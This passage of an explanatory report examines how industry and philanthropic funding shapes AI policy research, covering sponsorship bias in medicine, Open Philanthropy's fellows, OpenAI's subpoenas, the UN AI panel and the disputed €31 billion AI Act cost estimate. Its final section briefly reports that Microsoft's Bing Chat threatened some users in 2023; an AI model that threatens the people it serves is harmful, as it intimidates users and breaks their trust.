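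From these figures, Bak-Coleman and colleagues estimate that 80% of the papers had an author, editor or reviewer with some link to a company. This estimate is less certain than the 49% figure because the researchers assumed that anonymous reviewers have ties as often as named ones. They also counted a co-authored paper from three years ago as a loss of independence, which many scientists would dispute. On the other hand, the public records they used miss many company ties. When the researchers checked editors' CVs, they found that the public records included only 14% of the years in which a company funded an editor.

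The study offers some support for industrial distraction. Company ties were more common than expected in research on how people share misinformation, and less common than expected in research on how platforms work. They were close to the average in the other three topics, which included mental health. Bak-Coleman and colleagues cannot say whether money changed what scientists studied or went to scientists who already preferred those topics. They also did not test whether authors with and without company ties reach different findings on the same question. They did not release the dataset, because it would identify individuals, so others cannot easily check their classifications. O'Connor, who co-wrote both this paper and the earlier one, also campaigns for stricter disclosure.

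### What medicine shows about sponsors and results

The best evidence on whether sponsorship changes results comes from medicine. In the Cochrane systematic review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), Lundh and colleagues combined 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). If half of the other studies were favourable on each measure, about 64% of sponsored studies would report favourable results and 67% would reach favourable conclusions. The reviewers rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions. They had too few papers on harmful side effects to tell whether sponsorship affected those findings.

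*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found the same pattern in newer trials. Of the trials with only company funding, 92% favoured the company's product, compared with 80% of those with mixed funding.

Poor technique does not seem to explain the gap. Sponsored studies did as well as others on most standard checks, such as how researchers assigned patients to treatments. They did better on blinding, which keeps people in the trial from knowing who received which treatment. But their conclusions agreed with their own results less often than in other studies. Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) lists ways the reviewers think sponsors can affect an outcome, including the choice of question, the design, the analysis, selective reporting and "spin" in the conclusions. Most of these are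 legal, and a careful reader of the finished paper might not notice them.

Company funding can shift a field's findings even when no researcher is dishonest. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe how companies that made drugs for irregular heartbeat funded and promoted scientists whose methods tended to show that the drugs were safe and effective. Those scientists rose to prominence in the field, though each could have reported their results accurately. Part of the gap between company-funded studies and others may not be bias, since companies have reason to pay for large trials of the drugs that looked best in earlier tests. Lundh and colleagues compared existing studies and could not assign sponsors at random, so they cannot fully separate these explanations.

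The direction of the effect also seems to depend on what the sponsor wants to know. In animal studies of statins, which lower cholesterol, *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* reports the opposite pattern, with smaller measured effects in company-sponsored studies. This may be because a company deciding whether to pay for human trials would lose money if it overestimated a drug's benefits. Even so, 18 of 19 company-sponsored studies drew conclusions that favoured the drug, compared with 21 of 28 others, although chance could account for that difference.

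### Whether the medical evidence applies to AI policy

Medicine suits this kind of comparison because, as *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* points out, most trial reports declare their funding and trials in the same area are similar enough to combine. Papers on AI policy often lack both features. Some do not disclose their authors' company roles. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), counted five authors with undisclosed company roles among the seventeen on one article. AI policy papers also have no common outcome to measure. A drug trial has one product and usually one sponsor who wants it to work, whereas AI companies do not all want the same rules. The figure of 1.27 is therefore a poor guide to how large any effect on AI policy papers would be.

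Funding could affect findings more in policy research than in clinical trials, because policy authors have more freedom. Studies of whether a drug is worth its price are a closer parallel to policy research, since their answers depend heavily on the author's assumptions. *When Are Statins Cost-Effective in Cardiovascular Prevention*, a review of such studies, found that every company-sponsored study concluded that the sponsor's statin was good value.

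The effect could also be smaller, because readers can judge an argument for themselves but cannot rerun a trial. The philosopher Victor Kumar calls this point "real but misleading" in *Philosophy's Alignment Problem* (2026), his reply to the open letter. An author still decides which questions to raise and which objections to dismiss in a sentence, and readers do not see what the author left out.

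### The case for company ties

Academics who work with companies get data they could not otherwise get, and some of their ideas end up in products. For these reasons, Bak-Coleman and colleagues oppose "an absolute firewall" between universities and industry. Aitken and colleagues also cite a 2005 study in which industry-funded academics published more than their peers, and Bosten and Kleinberg cite Italian research in which output rose with industry funding up to a point, after which the benefit disappeared. But companies may prefer to fund people who already publish a lot. The same doubt applies to Gnewuch and Ruas's finding that 12% of company-funded AI papers were highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with other funding.

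Some of the companies' critics have industry ties themselves. Mohamed Abdalla, co-author of *The Grey Hoodie Project*, had been an intern at Google and received part of his funding from the Vector Institute. Jevin West, who helped count industry ties in social media research, had worked on a project with a $50,000 grant from Meta, though he says he received none of the money. His research centre has also taken money from Microsoft. Like the think tanks that criticise their funders, these cases show that industry ties don't always silence researchers, but critics could still be rarer among those who receive funding.

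Kumar argues that AI ethics has a bias against AI that is larger than the bias from company funding. Most of the literature criticises AI, he says, because journals and grant-makers reward people who find problems with it, and academics dislike what chatbots have done to their teaching. On this view, a few company-funded enthusiasts make the field slightly more balanced. Kumar takes no money from AI companies, but he acknowledges a grant from the John Templeton Foundation for the essay. He supports disclosure of all outside funding.

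In the comments on O'Connor and Callender's article, Callender replied to Kumar that industry-funded work can be influential even when it is a minority of the research. He said that public and non-profit bodies paid for most of the research linking smoking to cancer, and that a handful of scientists who denied climate change still had a large effect, because industry-funded work reached Congress, local commissions and the press. His examples show that this can happen, but not that it has happened with AI. Kumar supports his description of the literature by listing its usual topics, but he does not count papers.

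## Philanthropic money and the dispute over whose interests it serves

A foundation has no AI model to sell, so a strict rule on models does not cut its income. But it has a view of which risks matter, and it funds people who work on them. Some foundation donors also own shares in AI companies or have friends or relatives who run them. A grant from such a donor is a funder tie even though no company has paid for anything.

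### The main funders

Coefficient Giving, known as Open Philanthropy until late 2025, distributes money mainly from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*, published by the newsletter Transformer, calls it the main funder of AI safety and discloses that it is also Transformer's main funder. Coefficient Giving has made more than $4 billion in grants since 2014, according to Longterm Wiki, a reference site on AI safety, but that total includes other causes, such as global health. In September 2025 it recommended $28.7 million over three years for the research non-profit FAR.AI, partly for a governance team, according to Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI* page. Policy groups typically get less. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance mentions $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years, for projects that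 help "mitigate catastrophic risks from advanced AI".

The Future of Life Institute makes grants and also campaigns under its own name. Much of its money came from a 2021 gift of cryptocurrency worth hundreds of millions of dollars. It organised the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful models, and in 2026 it gathered signatures for a declaration of AI policy priorities, including "Accountability for AI companies". The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) lists labour unions, a conservative think tank, Steve Bannon and Bernie Sanders among the declaration's supporters.

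Other foundations pay for work on rights, labour and the harms of AI systems already in use. In October 2025 ten of them, led by the MacArthur Foundation and Omidyar Network, announced Humanity AI, a plan to spend $500 million over five years. One member, the Packard Foundation, has given $150,000 to the GovAI Coalition, in which staff of American public agencies promote responsible use of AI in government. Packard has also given $75,000 to the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which gets most of its money from funders focused on AI safety, so the two groups overlap a little in whom they fund.

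### Funded fellows in Washington

Horizon places people with technical training in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks, and pays their salaries. A 1970 law allows non-profits to do this. Politico's October 2023 article *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* remains the fullest account of the programme's ties.

Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million for the first group of Horizon fellows. The three senators who led on AI legislation under the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Another senator, Richard Blumenthal, was planning a licensing system for advanced AI, and his Horizon fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Other fellows worked in the defence, homeland security and state departments and for two congressional committees important to AI rules.

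Politico also documented links between the funder and two AI companies. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz took part in a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021. A senior Open Philanthropy official sat on Anthropic's board. Open Philanthropy's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, was married to Anthropic's president and had once shared a home with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

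Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called the arrangement a conflict of interest and said fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has an interest. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that experts funded by Open Philanthropy would push for licensing and so entrench the leading companies. David Skaggs, a former chair of the board of the congressional ethics office, thought paying through Horizon looked like an attempt to hide where the money came from. Lazzaro (2023), summarising the story for Fortune, wrote that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence across Washington". The secrecy was only partial, however, since Horizon's website listed placements and at least some fellows' previous jobs.

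Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the programme pursues no policy goals, does not select for belief in long-term risks and does not direct fellows to particular congressional offices. Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, Mike Levine, said it had played no active part in screening, training or placing fellows. In 2022, however, Open Philanthropy wrote that the fellowship would consider candidates "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks", though it added that it valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview.

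Zwetsloot also said that Horizon now operated independently, but did not answer when asked how much of its money still came from Open Philanthropy. Tax filings collected by Granted AI, a grants database, show that Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023, nearly all of the foundation money in the database's list. For 2024, Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* lists $7.5 million from National Philanthropic Trust and $3.4 million from Vanguard Charitable. Both pass on other people's donations, so the filings do not identify the original donors.

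Both organisations pointed out that other groups, such as TechCongress and the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), also fund fellows in Congress. Horizon has since given $240,000 to TechCongress and $150,000 to AAAS, according to Impala's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*. Longterm Wiki reports that Horizon has placed more than 150 people, and that more than 90% went on to full-time jobs in policy or government. Any effect on policy could therefore continue long after a fellowship ends.

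The fellows' effect on legislation is much harder to establish than their funding. Open Philanthropy said on its website that fellows would help draft legislation, and at least two attended a closed Senate forum on AI. However, Politico does not identify a provision that a fellow wrote or changed. Several offices replied that the senator makes the decisions or that senior staff supervise the fellow. Blumenthal's office would not say whether his fellow was working on the licensing plan, which did not become law in that Congress.

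The article's evidence about think tanks is stronger. In April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a RAND researcher, emailed members of Omidyar Network a detailed proposal for licensing advanced AI. He said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff of both parties, and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. That month, Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million for research on risks from advanced AI. Jason Matheny, RAND's chief executive, controlled how RAND spent the grant. He also recommended licensing to Congress, and later joined the trust that helps govern Anthropic. RAND said that Alstott wanted privacy because the draft was unfinished, that the grants had no bearing on its recommendations and that Matheny had no financial interest in Anthropic.

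The email shows Alstott, a researcher at a funded institute, promoting a specific rule to Congress without publishing it. It does not show that the grant changed his mind, and the grant probably did not, because he was already well known as an effective altruist. Effective altruists try to do the most good with their donations, and many give priority to catastrophic risks from AI. Open Philanthropy seems to have paid people who already agreed with it, as SOMO accuses companies of doing.

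Philanthropically funded groups are also more likely than the Brussels think tanks to depend on one donor. CEPS caps each corporate donor's share of its income, while Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology got almost all of its money from Open Philanthropy, including $55 million before its launch in 2019 and $42 million in 2021. The centre says it has complete discretion over its research and recommendations. That may be true, but it cannot offer the usual defence that it could survive the loss of any one funder.

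### OpenAI's subpoenas

In 2025 OpenAI used a lawsuit to try to find out who was funding its critics. Elon Musk was suing the company over its move away from non-profit status, and OpenAI's lawyers demanded documents from groups that had criticised the move or supported AI regulation. At least seven non-profits received subpoenas, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). The Verge's *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* names several of them, including Encode, the San Francisco Foundation and the Future of Life Institute, and reports that OpenAI used many of the subpoenas to ask about funding from Musk. OpenAI's leaders apparently also suspected Mark Zuckerberg, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gets Conspiracy-Brained, Subpoenas Nonprofits*.

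Encode had campaigned for SB 53, a California bill that requires the largest AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The legislature was still debating the bill in early August, when Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, received one subpoena for Encode and another for himself, according to *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025). In a statement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #15*, Calvin said that a sheriff's deputy came to his home and that OpenAI wanted his private messages with California legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. He said that Encode had no funding from Musk and had never spoken to him, and accused OpenAI of using an unrelated case to intimidate the bill's supporters.

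Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, disputed that the case was unrelated, saying Encode had sided with Musk early on. According to The Decoder, he said the company was looking for conflicts of interest and ties to competitors, and that delivery by a sheriff is normal. He also said OpenAI had not opposed SB 53 and had only asked for "harmonization with other standards".

Public records confirm that OpenAI issued the subpoenas, but not that the arrangement it was looking for existed. Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million in 2015, so asking it about him was not absurd, but a ten-year-old gift is poor evidence that he was behind a campaign in 2025. The intimidation charge is stronger for the demand for Calvin's messages to legislators than for the questions about donors, because OpenAI could learn whether Musk funded Encode without reading what Encode's lawyer wrote about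 a bill. OpenAI's motive is still a matter of inference. The subpoenas did not stop California from enacting SB 53 in September 2025, though answering them must have taken the groups' time.

### The Anthropic allies story

A year later, Anthropic was the company under suspicion. Crozier (2026) reported in the Washington Examiner article *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* that Anthropic's allies back organisations that warn about the harms of AI.

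The Tarbell Center, for example, pays the salaries of journalists who cover AI in established newsrooms. According to an earlier Examiner article, *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*, NBC disclosed that the Future of Life Institute partly funds the centre. Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded the institute, was an early investor in Anthropic. This financially links an Anthropic shareholder to a reporter's salary, but only through two organisations and a newsroom, none of which Anthropic controls. Tarbell's director says that fellows and their newsrooms have complete autonomy.

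If the money made coverage friendlier to Anthropic, Tarbell fellows should write about the company more favourably than other reporters do, and comparing their articles could test this. The institute's own policy also makes a favour to Anthropic seem unlikely, since a pause in training the most powerful models would stop Anthropic's work as well as OpenAI's.

The Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) goes further and describes a "reinforcing system". In this account, safety groups publicise alarming incidents, donors subsidise journalists to cover them, and the resulting fear brings more power to evaluators, which investors in the AI companies also support. The foundation campaigns against what it sees as online censorship. Much of its evidence concerns people's earlier jobs and affiliations. Its most detailed example is a researcher who advised a programme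 at OpenAI. The foundation also objects to the head of the evaluator METR partly for favouring open borders, which has nothing to do with whether METR's tests are sound.

Anthropic's political spending is more direct evidence of what the company wants. It has given Public First Action $40 million, including a second $20 million in late July (Earle, 2026, *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress*). Its chief executive, Amodei, personally gave $1 million to a political committee that supports AI safeguards (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*). Because this money comes from a company and its chief executive, it belongs in the same category as the corporate lobbying on the other side. It does not show that foundations' grants serve the same purpose.

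### The UN's scientific panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 to write yearly assessments for governments. Its 40 members, chosen from more than 2,600 applicants, serve in a personal capacity. According to the UN's *FAQ*, they must disclose any potential conflict of interest, and the UN does not review or approve their findings.

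The panel's preliminary report came out in July 2026. That month, *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) pointed out that the report named its funders, Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, but gave no amounts or conditions. The report also contained no declarations of members' interests. This is compatible with the UN's statement, because members can disclose interests to the UN without making them public. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, the panel's founding resolution left such procedures vague, whereas governments set the conflict-of-interest rules for the UN's climate panel.

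In September, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* that the UN's AI panel has close ties to donors who financed the AI companies it assessed, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. At least one such connection was already public. Yoshua Bengio, one of the panel's two co-chairs, is co-president of LawZero, a safety research non-profit whose early donors included Open Philanthropy and Tallinn. The other co-chair, Maria Ressa, is a journalist best known for her work on press freedom and disinformation.

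An acknowledged conflict means a member's interests could have affected their judgement, not that they did. Tucker and colleagues noticed that the report gives more space to the most advanced models and catastrophic risk than to the harms of existing systems, and that this matches the research of some prominent members. They do not doubt those members' integrity, and they call the missing disclosures "not evidence of capture". They object that the panel never explained how it ranked its topics, so readers cannot tell whether the emphasis reflects the evidence or who sat on the panel. The panel's one declared private funder, Omidyar Network, does not obviously explain the emphasis, since it helps lead Humanity AI.

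Another critic, Salvaggio (2026), argues in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* that the report's definition of AI favours companies. He says it leaves out the people who design and train the systems, which makes it harder to hold them responsible. That would suit any AI company, but he traces the wording to earlier OECD and EU definitions rather than to a donor.

The critics disclose ties of their own. Dignum sat on the UN body that proposed the panel, and Tech Policy Press, which published both July articles, has taken grants from Omidyar Network.

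### Whether safety philanthropy helps the leading companies

If safety funding serves AI companies, they should generally support what the funded groups ask for. The companies were divided on three proposals from the past few years.

| Proposal | Supporters in the safety camp | AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Federal licences for advanced AI (2023) | Researchers at RAND and the Center for a New American Security | OpenAI's chief executive in favour, an Anthropic co-founder against |
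| California's SB 53 (2025) | Encode | Anthropic in favour; OpenAI asked for changes but says it did not oppose the bill |
| No override of state laws without stronger federal safeguards (2026) | Public First Action | Anthropic funds the campaign; OpenAI's president funds the opposing one |

These positions count against the idea that safety philanthropy serves the industry as a whole. The second and third rows fit the narrower charge that it serves Anthropic, but Anthropic's founders and the safety donors come from the same social circle and share many beliefs, so they would often agree even if no money had changed hands. The first row is more informative because it records a disagreement between them. Anthropic's Jack Clark said publicly that licensing "looks like picking winners" while Open Philanthropy's grantees were promoting licences and an Open Philanthropy official sat on Anthropic's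 board.

Moskovitz promised to put any returns from his Anthropic investment into philanthropy. That removes the motive of personal profit but leaves a financial interest, because a more valuable Anthropic would give his foundation more to spend.

There is also a dispute about whom strict rules would hurt. Raji told Politico that only a few companies could cope with a licensing system. Levine replied that rules for the most advanced models would burden OpenAI and Anthropic and spare start-ups, which build less dangerous systems. Both could be right about different firms. A start-up whose models stay below the licensing threshold would gain an advantage, while a challenger trying to catch up with the leaders would have to pay for a licence just as it became a serious competitor. *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top* (Doescher, 2026) makes the second point about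 Anthropic, arguing that the company needs to keep its place in what is effectively an oligopoly. This gives Anthropic a commercial motive to support regulation, but it may also believe in the rules.

### Whether it draws attention away from present harms

The other main charge is that philanthropic funding for AI safety steers lawmakers towards speculative risks. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who co-wrote the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, told Politico that Congress has little patience for technology and may act only once. If so, focusing on extinction would leave less time for bias, privacy and copyright. RAND answered that analysts can study both.

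Coefficient Giving's call for proposals favours one set of subjects, and licences for advanced models would do little about a biased hiring tool, but there is less evidence that present-day concerns lost out as a result. To show this, critics would need to name a bill on bias or privacy that stalled because legislators had turned to catastrophic risk, and Politico's article includes no such bill. Raji's complaint in 2023 that the safety side far outspent its critics is also somewhat out of date, since Humanity AI has promised an average of $100 million a year. The Future of Life Institute's declaration also includes a demand for company accountability, which would help people harmed by today's systems too.

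### Who benefits from the accusations

Safety groups often reply that these charges help companies that want no rules, and some of the accusers do want fewer rules. Fortune (2025) reported that in October 2025 Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, attacked an "AI safety industrial complex" that he said was trying to regulate the whole country through California. *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* (Zeff, 2025) reported that safety groups that same week called such remarks from the White House and OpenAI an attempt to intimidate critics. A week after Crozier's article about Anthropic's allies, *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reported that the president's supporters were trying to make Amodei the face of AI "doomerism".

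Opponents of regulation have also circulated inflated figures. Bull Moose Project's *The $43 Billion Machine* puts Coefficient Giving at the centre of a network of donors and "captive think tanks". The New York Post reported the paper's totals, $5.9 billion spent and $37.8 billion pledged, next to a quotation from the head of Build American AI, the advertising arm of the campaign that OpenAI's president helps fund. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* quotes the Post's article and calls it deceptive. By Bull Moose Project's own count, about $611 million went to candidates, political groups with undisclosed donors and AI safety organisations combined. That is a large sum, but it is about a tenth of the network's spending and 1.4% of the headline figure.

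The safety groups' reply doesn't work against every critic. Raji and Venkatasubramanian want more regulation of AI companies, and so do many civil rights groups. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, which is also critical of the industry, says that Anthropic has concentrated too much on future catastrophes and too little on harm from its current products. Even some campaigners against AI risk dislike the main funder, Open Philanthropy. According to Transformer's guide, one such group spends more than 500 words criticising it when explaining its plans. Transformer, which depends on Open Philanthropy, has also criticised its own side. *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* points out that Leading the Future, the committee opposing state AI laws, names all its direct donors, while Public First Action uses a type of non-profit that can keep its donors secret.

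## How funded research frames AI risk

Arguments about AI rules follow familiar patterns, and people with and without funder ties use most of them. The table applies Entman's four parts of framing to seven common frames.

| Frame | Problem | Cause | Moral judgement | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation against innovation | Useful products arrive late or never | Strict rules | Lawmakers deny people the benefits | Fewer or softer rules |
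| Red tape | Companies spend money on paperwork | Broad or overlapping laws | The spending is wasteful | Narrower definitions, simpler duties |
| National competition | A rival country takes the lead | Rules that slow domestic companies | Slowing them is reckless | Lighter rules, state support |
| Regulate uses, not models | AI does harm in a particular setting | Whoever chose to use it there | The user is responsible | Separate rules for each use |
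| Wait for more evidence | Lawmakers act on guesses | Poor understanding of the risks | Acting on speculation is irresponsible | Research first, binding rules later |
| Catastrophic risk first | Future models could do enormous harm | Fast development, weak safeguards | Failing to prepare is reckless | Tests, licences or emergency powers |
| Present harms first | AI systems already mistreat people | Companies with too much power | Companies should answer for the harm | Bans, prior testing, antitrust action |

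### Who gains from each frame

In *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?*, Mueller (2021) called the draft AI Act "the world's most restrictive regulation" of AI tools. He wrote the report for the Center for Data Innovation, part of the company-funded think tank ITIF. The introduction on ITIF's website frames the law as a threat to innovation that would deter investment in start-ups and drive entrepreneurs abroad. If lawmakers accepted this argument and softened the Act, every company with duties under it would gain, while people harmed by AI systems would have less protection.

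Four months later, *More Than Meets The AI* (Barczentewicz and Mueller, 2021) argued that the Act defined AI so broadly that it would impose "hidden costs" on a wide range of software, and called for a narrower definition. A narrower definition would mainly help makers of simpler programs, since a large language model would count as AI under almost any definition. For *Sandboxing the AI Act* (2023), the trade association DIGITALEUROPE studied compliance by interviewing nine start-ups and small firms that it had picked from the nominees for its own award. Nine interviews can show what kinds of difficulty companies expect, but not how common or expensive they would be.

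Framing AI as a national competition helps a country's leading companies, because it treats their success as the country's. Razis (2021), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce soon after the EU proposed the AI Act, said American policymakers were "rightly focused on boosting America's competitiveness". Companies can make the same argument in every country at once. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, describes governments removing safeguards because each fears that another will dominate AI. He accepts that AI creates national security problems, but thinks they call for stronger regulation.

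Model providers benefit from the idea that governments should regulate how AI is used, because the duties then fall on their customers, such as a hospital that uses a chatbot. The idea also has support outside industry. The European Commission paid for *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, in which Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021) concluded that AI risks are "heavily dependent on the context and the specific use". *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) describes a continuing split between people who want to adapt existing rules and people who think generative AI is new enough to need its own laws.

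One objection to regulating only the uses of AI comes from game theory. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) analyzes a mathematical game in which a regulator sets a minimum safety standard, a developer builds a general-purpose model, and specialist companies adapt it. In this game, weak standards that bind only the specialists can make the final product less safe, presumably because the developer leaves the safety work to them. Suitable standards for both give better results than no regulation. The game simplifies the market, and nobody has yet shown the same effect in a real one.

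Casper and colleagues quote Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, as arguing that governments should depart from existing rules only "once we understand the marginal risks of AI", meaning the risks it adds to those of other computer systems. Waiting benefits companies that already sell AI, and their investors, because the companies face no new duties while the research continues.

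LawAI, a research institute, uses a version of the catastrophic risk frame that would require little of companies for now. It argues that governments should keep their options open, because AI could transform society as much as the industrial revolution did, possibly within ten years, and nobody knows what such systems will be able to do. Governments that agree will need safety researchers and evaluators, who would gain money and influence. Leading developers could also gain if the eventual rules included licences.

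Tech Policy Press' *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium* puts present harms first. It calls for bans on the worst abuses, tests before release, limits on the personal data companies collect, and stronger antitrust enforcement. People whom AI systems judge or monitor would benefit most directly. Antitrust action would also help smaller competitors, which may be less careful than the companies they replace.

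### How often the frames appear in the news

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, tried to count these arguments in news coverage, as part of a wider study of how companies influence rules. They listed 27 "mechanisms" of capture in five categories:

- direct influence on policy, such as lobbying
- conflicts of interest, such as officials who own shares in companies they regulate
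- market pressure, such as recruiting small firms to oppose a rule
- evasion of the law, such as ignoring copyright
- influence over research and public debate, such as funding academics or exaggerating what a technology can do

The researchers then looked for the mechanisms in 100 articles. They drew 25 at random from a collection they had built. The other 75 were Reuters stories from around the time of the AI Act trilogues and the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France, between late 2023 and early 2025.

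The team found 249 instances of capture mechanisms, and 49 articles with at least one narrative that, in its view, served to justify capture. The most common narrative, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16% of articles, followed by red tape in 15%. Appeals to the national interest came third and competitiveness fourth, at 12%. In eight articles, the competitiveness argument appeared alongside a government that had adopted industry's framing, so governments spread it too.

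The articles the researchers collected themselves push these figures up, because they were about regulation and capture. Among the Reuters stories alone, the innovation narrative appeared in ten articles (13%) and red tape in eight (11%). The coding also left room for judgement. Two readers initially chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100 articles, and settled the others by discussion.

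The 16% figure comes from news stories, so it does not measure how often think tanks use the innovation frame. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure whether any mechanism changed a rule. They looked only for narratives that favour industry, so they could not find out how often people put catastrophic risk or present harms first. Their idea of capture is also very broad. It includes disregarding existing law, one of the most common mechanisms they found, but a company that breaks copyright law has not captured a regulator. A company that says a rule will stifle innovation may be right, even if it has a selfish reason to say so. The team's laboratory takes grants from the MacArthur Foundation, which co-leads the Humanity AI fund, and from part of the Omidyar Group.

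### The €31 billion claim

Mueller's report added figures to the innovation and red-tape frames, claiming that the AI Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and reduce AI investment by almost 20%. The cost figure came from the Commission's own study, which Renda and colleagues at CEPS had written with two consultancies.

Renda and colleagues started with an average AI system that costs €170,000 to develop. They estimated the staff time and purchases a company would need to meet each of five requirements covering training data, record-keeping, information for users, human oversight, and accuracy and robustness. The total was €29,277, or about 17% of the development cost. This assumes the company doesn't already do any of the required work.

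They then scaled this up to the whole market. Under the higher of their two forecasts, the EU would invest about €182 billion in AI from 2021 to 2025, and 17.2% of that is €31.3 billion. Mueller's total therefore matches a calculation in which every AI system in the EU bears the full cost. The draft Act, however, put most of its requirements only on high-risk systems, which Renda and colleagues assumed were 10% of the total. They also expected companies to be doing some of the work anyway, enough to cut the bill by 36% by 2025. Adding up the study's yearly figures gives these totals:

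| What the calculation covers | EU cost, 2021–2025 |
|---|---|
| All AI systems, at full cost | €31.3 billion |
| All AI systems, minus work companies would do anyway | €24.2 billion |
| High-risk systems only, minus that work | €2.4 billion |
| High-risk systems only, minus that work, plus certification | €4.4 billion |

Most of the difference comes from the share of systems that count as high-risk. The 10% is an assumption, and Renda and colleagues say the true share is unknown. The Commission expected between 5% and 15%. At 15%, the cost including certification would be about €6.6 billion, and it would reach €31 billion only if about 70% of systems were high-risk. Mueller classed about 35% of the economy's sectors, by value, as high-risk. If 35% of AI systems were high-risk, the cost would be about €15.5 billion, half of his €31 billion headline figure.

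*Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (CEPS, 2021), the study team's reply, came out two months after the report. It objected that Mueller had applied the 17% to all AI investment and ignored existing practice, and the study's original tables support both objections. It added that the Act lists particular uses, not whole sectors. In education, for example, the Act covers systems that assess students or decide who gets a place, but not everything else a school might buy.

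CEPS's reply was weaker on a second number. In a press release, *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, Mueller said that deploying a high-risk system would cost a typical small or mid-sized firm up to €400,000. CEPS answered that its original numbers were different and that he had probably added two of them together. But his figure is in the study, which gives a range of €264,400 to €401,450 for a 100-person firm that has to set up a quality management system (a set of documented procedures and checks) and get one product examined.

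Mueller's €400,000 figure is still misleading because it is the top of the range for a firm that starts from nothing. A 50-person firm that already had the required system would pay roughly €159,000 to €202,000. In addition, the requirement applies to companies that provide high-risk AI, not to those that merely deploy it.

In ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Mueller defended his work by saying that his figure included the cost of a quality management system and that the debate depended on how many AI systems were high-risk. He was right about the second point, but the first does not explain the €31 billion, because the study reaches that total without the cost of a quality management system. The predicted fall in investment also needs separate evidence, since a 17% rise in costs does not show how much less companies will invest.

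The Commission's study may also have underestimated the cost, because it left out fees for outside lawyers and consultants and the cost of delay while a company waits for certification. Haataja and Bryson, in *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?*, criticised the Commission's analysis and commented on Mueller's. None of the totals subtracts the value of harm the rules might prevent, so even an accurate total could not show whether the Act was worth its cost.

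The Next Web's *Big tech tries to derail EU AI policy with ‘warnings’* (2021) advised readers to check the biographies of a think tank's board members before trusting its reports. That is sensible advice, but funder ties do not establish why the error happened. DataGuidance, a compliance news service, made the same error when it summarised the study as putting compliance at 17% of total AI investment costs. CEPS, whose researchers corrected Mueller, has also had large technology companies as members.

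### The demand for evidence

Evidence-based policy is an effective frame because few people would say they oppose it. Casper and colleagues argue that it becomes harmful when officials demand so much proof that they cannot act. In their view, the available evidence leaves out important risks. Companies disclose selectively. For example, after Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what went wrong. Some harms are also harder to measure than others. And officials cannot use past data to predict a disaster without precedent. The space shuttle Challenger, for instance, completed nine successful flights before it broke apart during its tenth launch.

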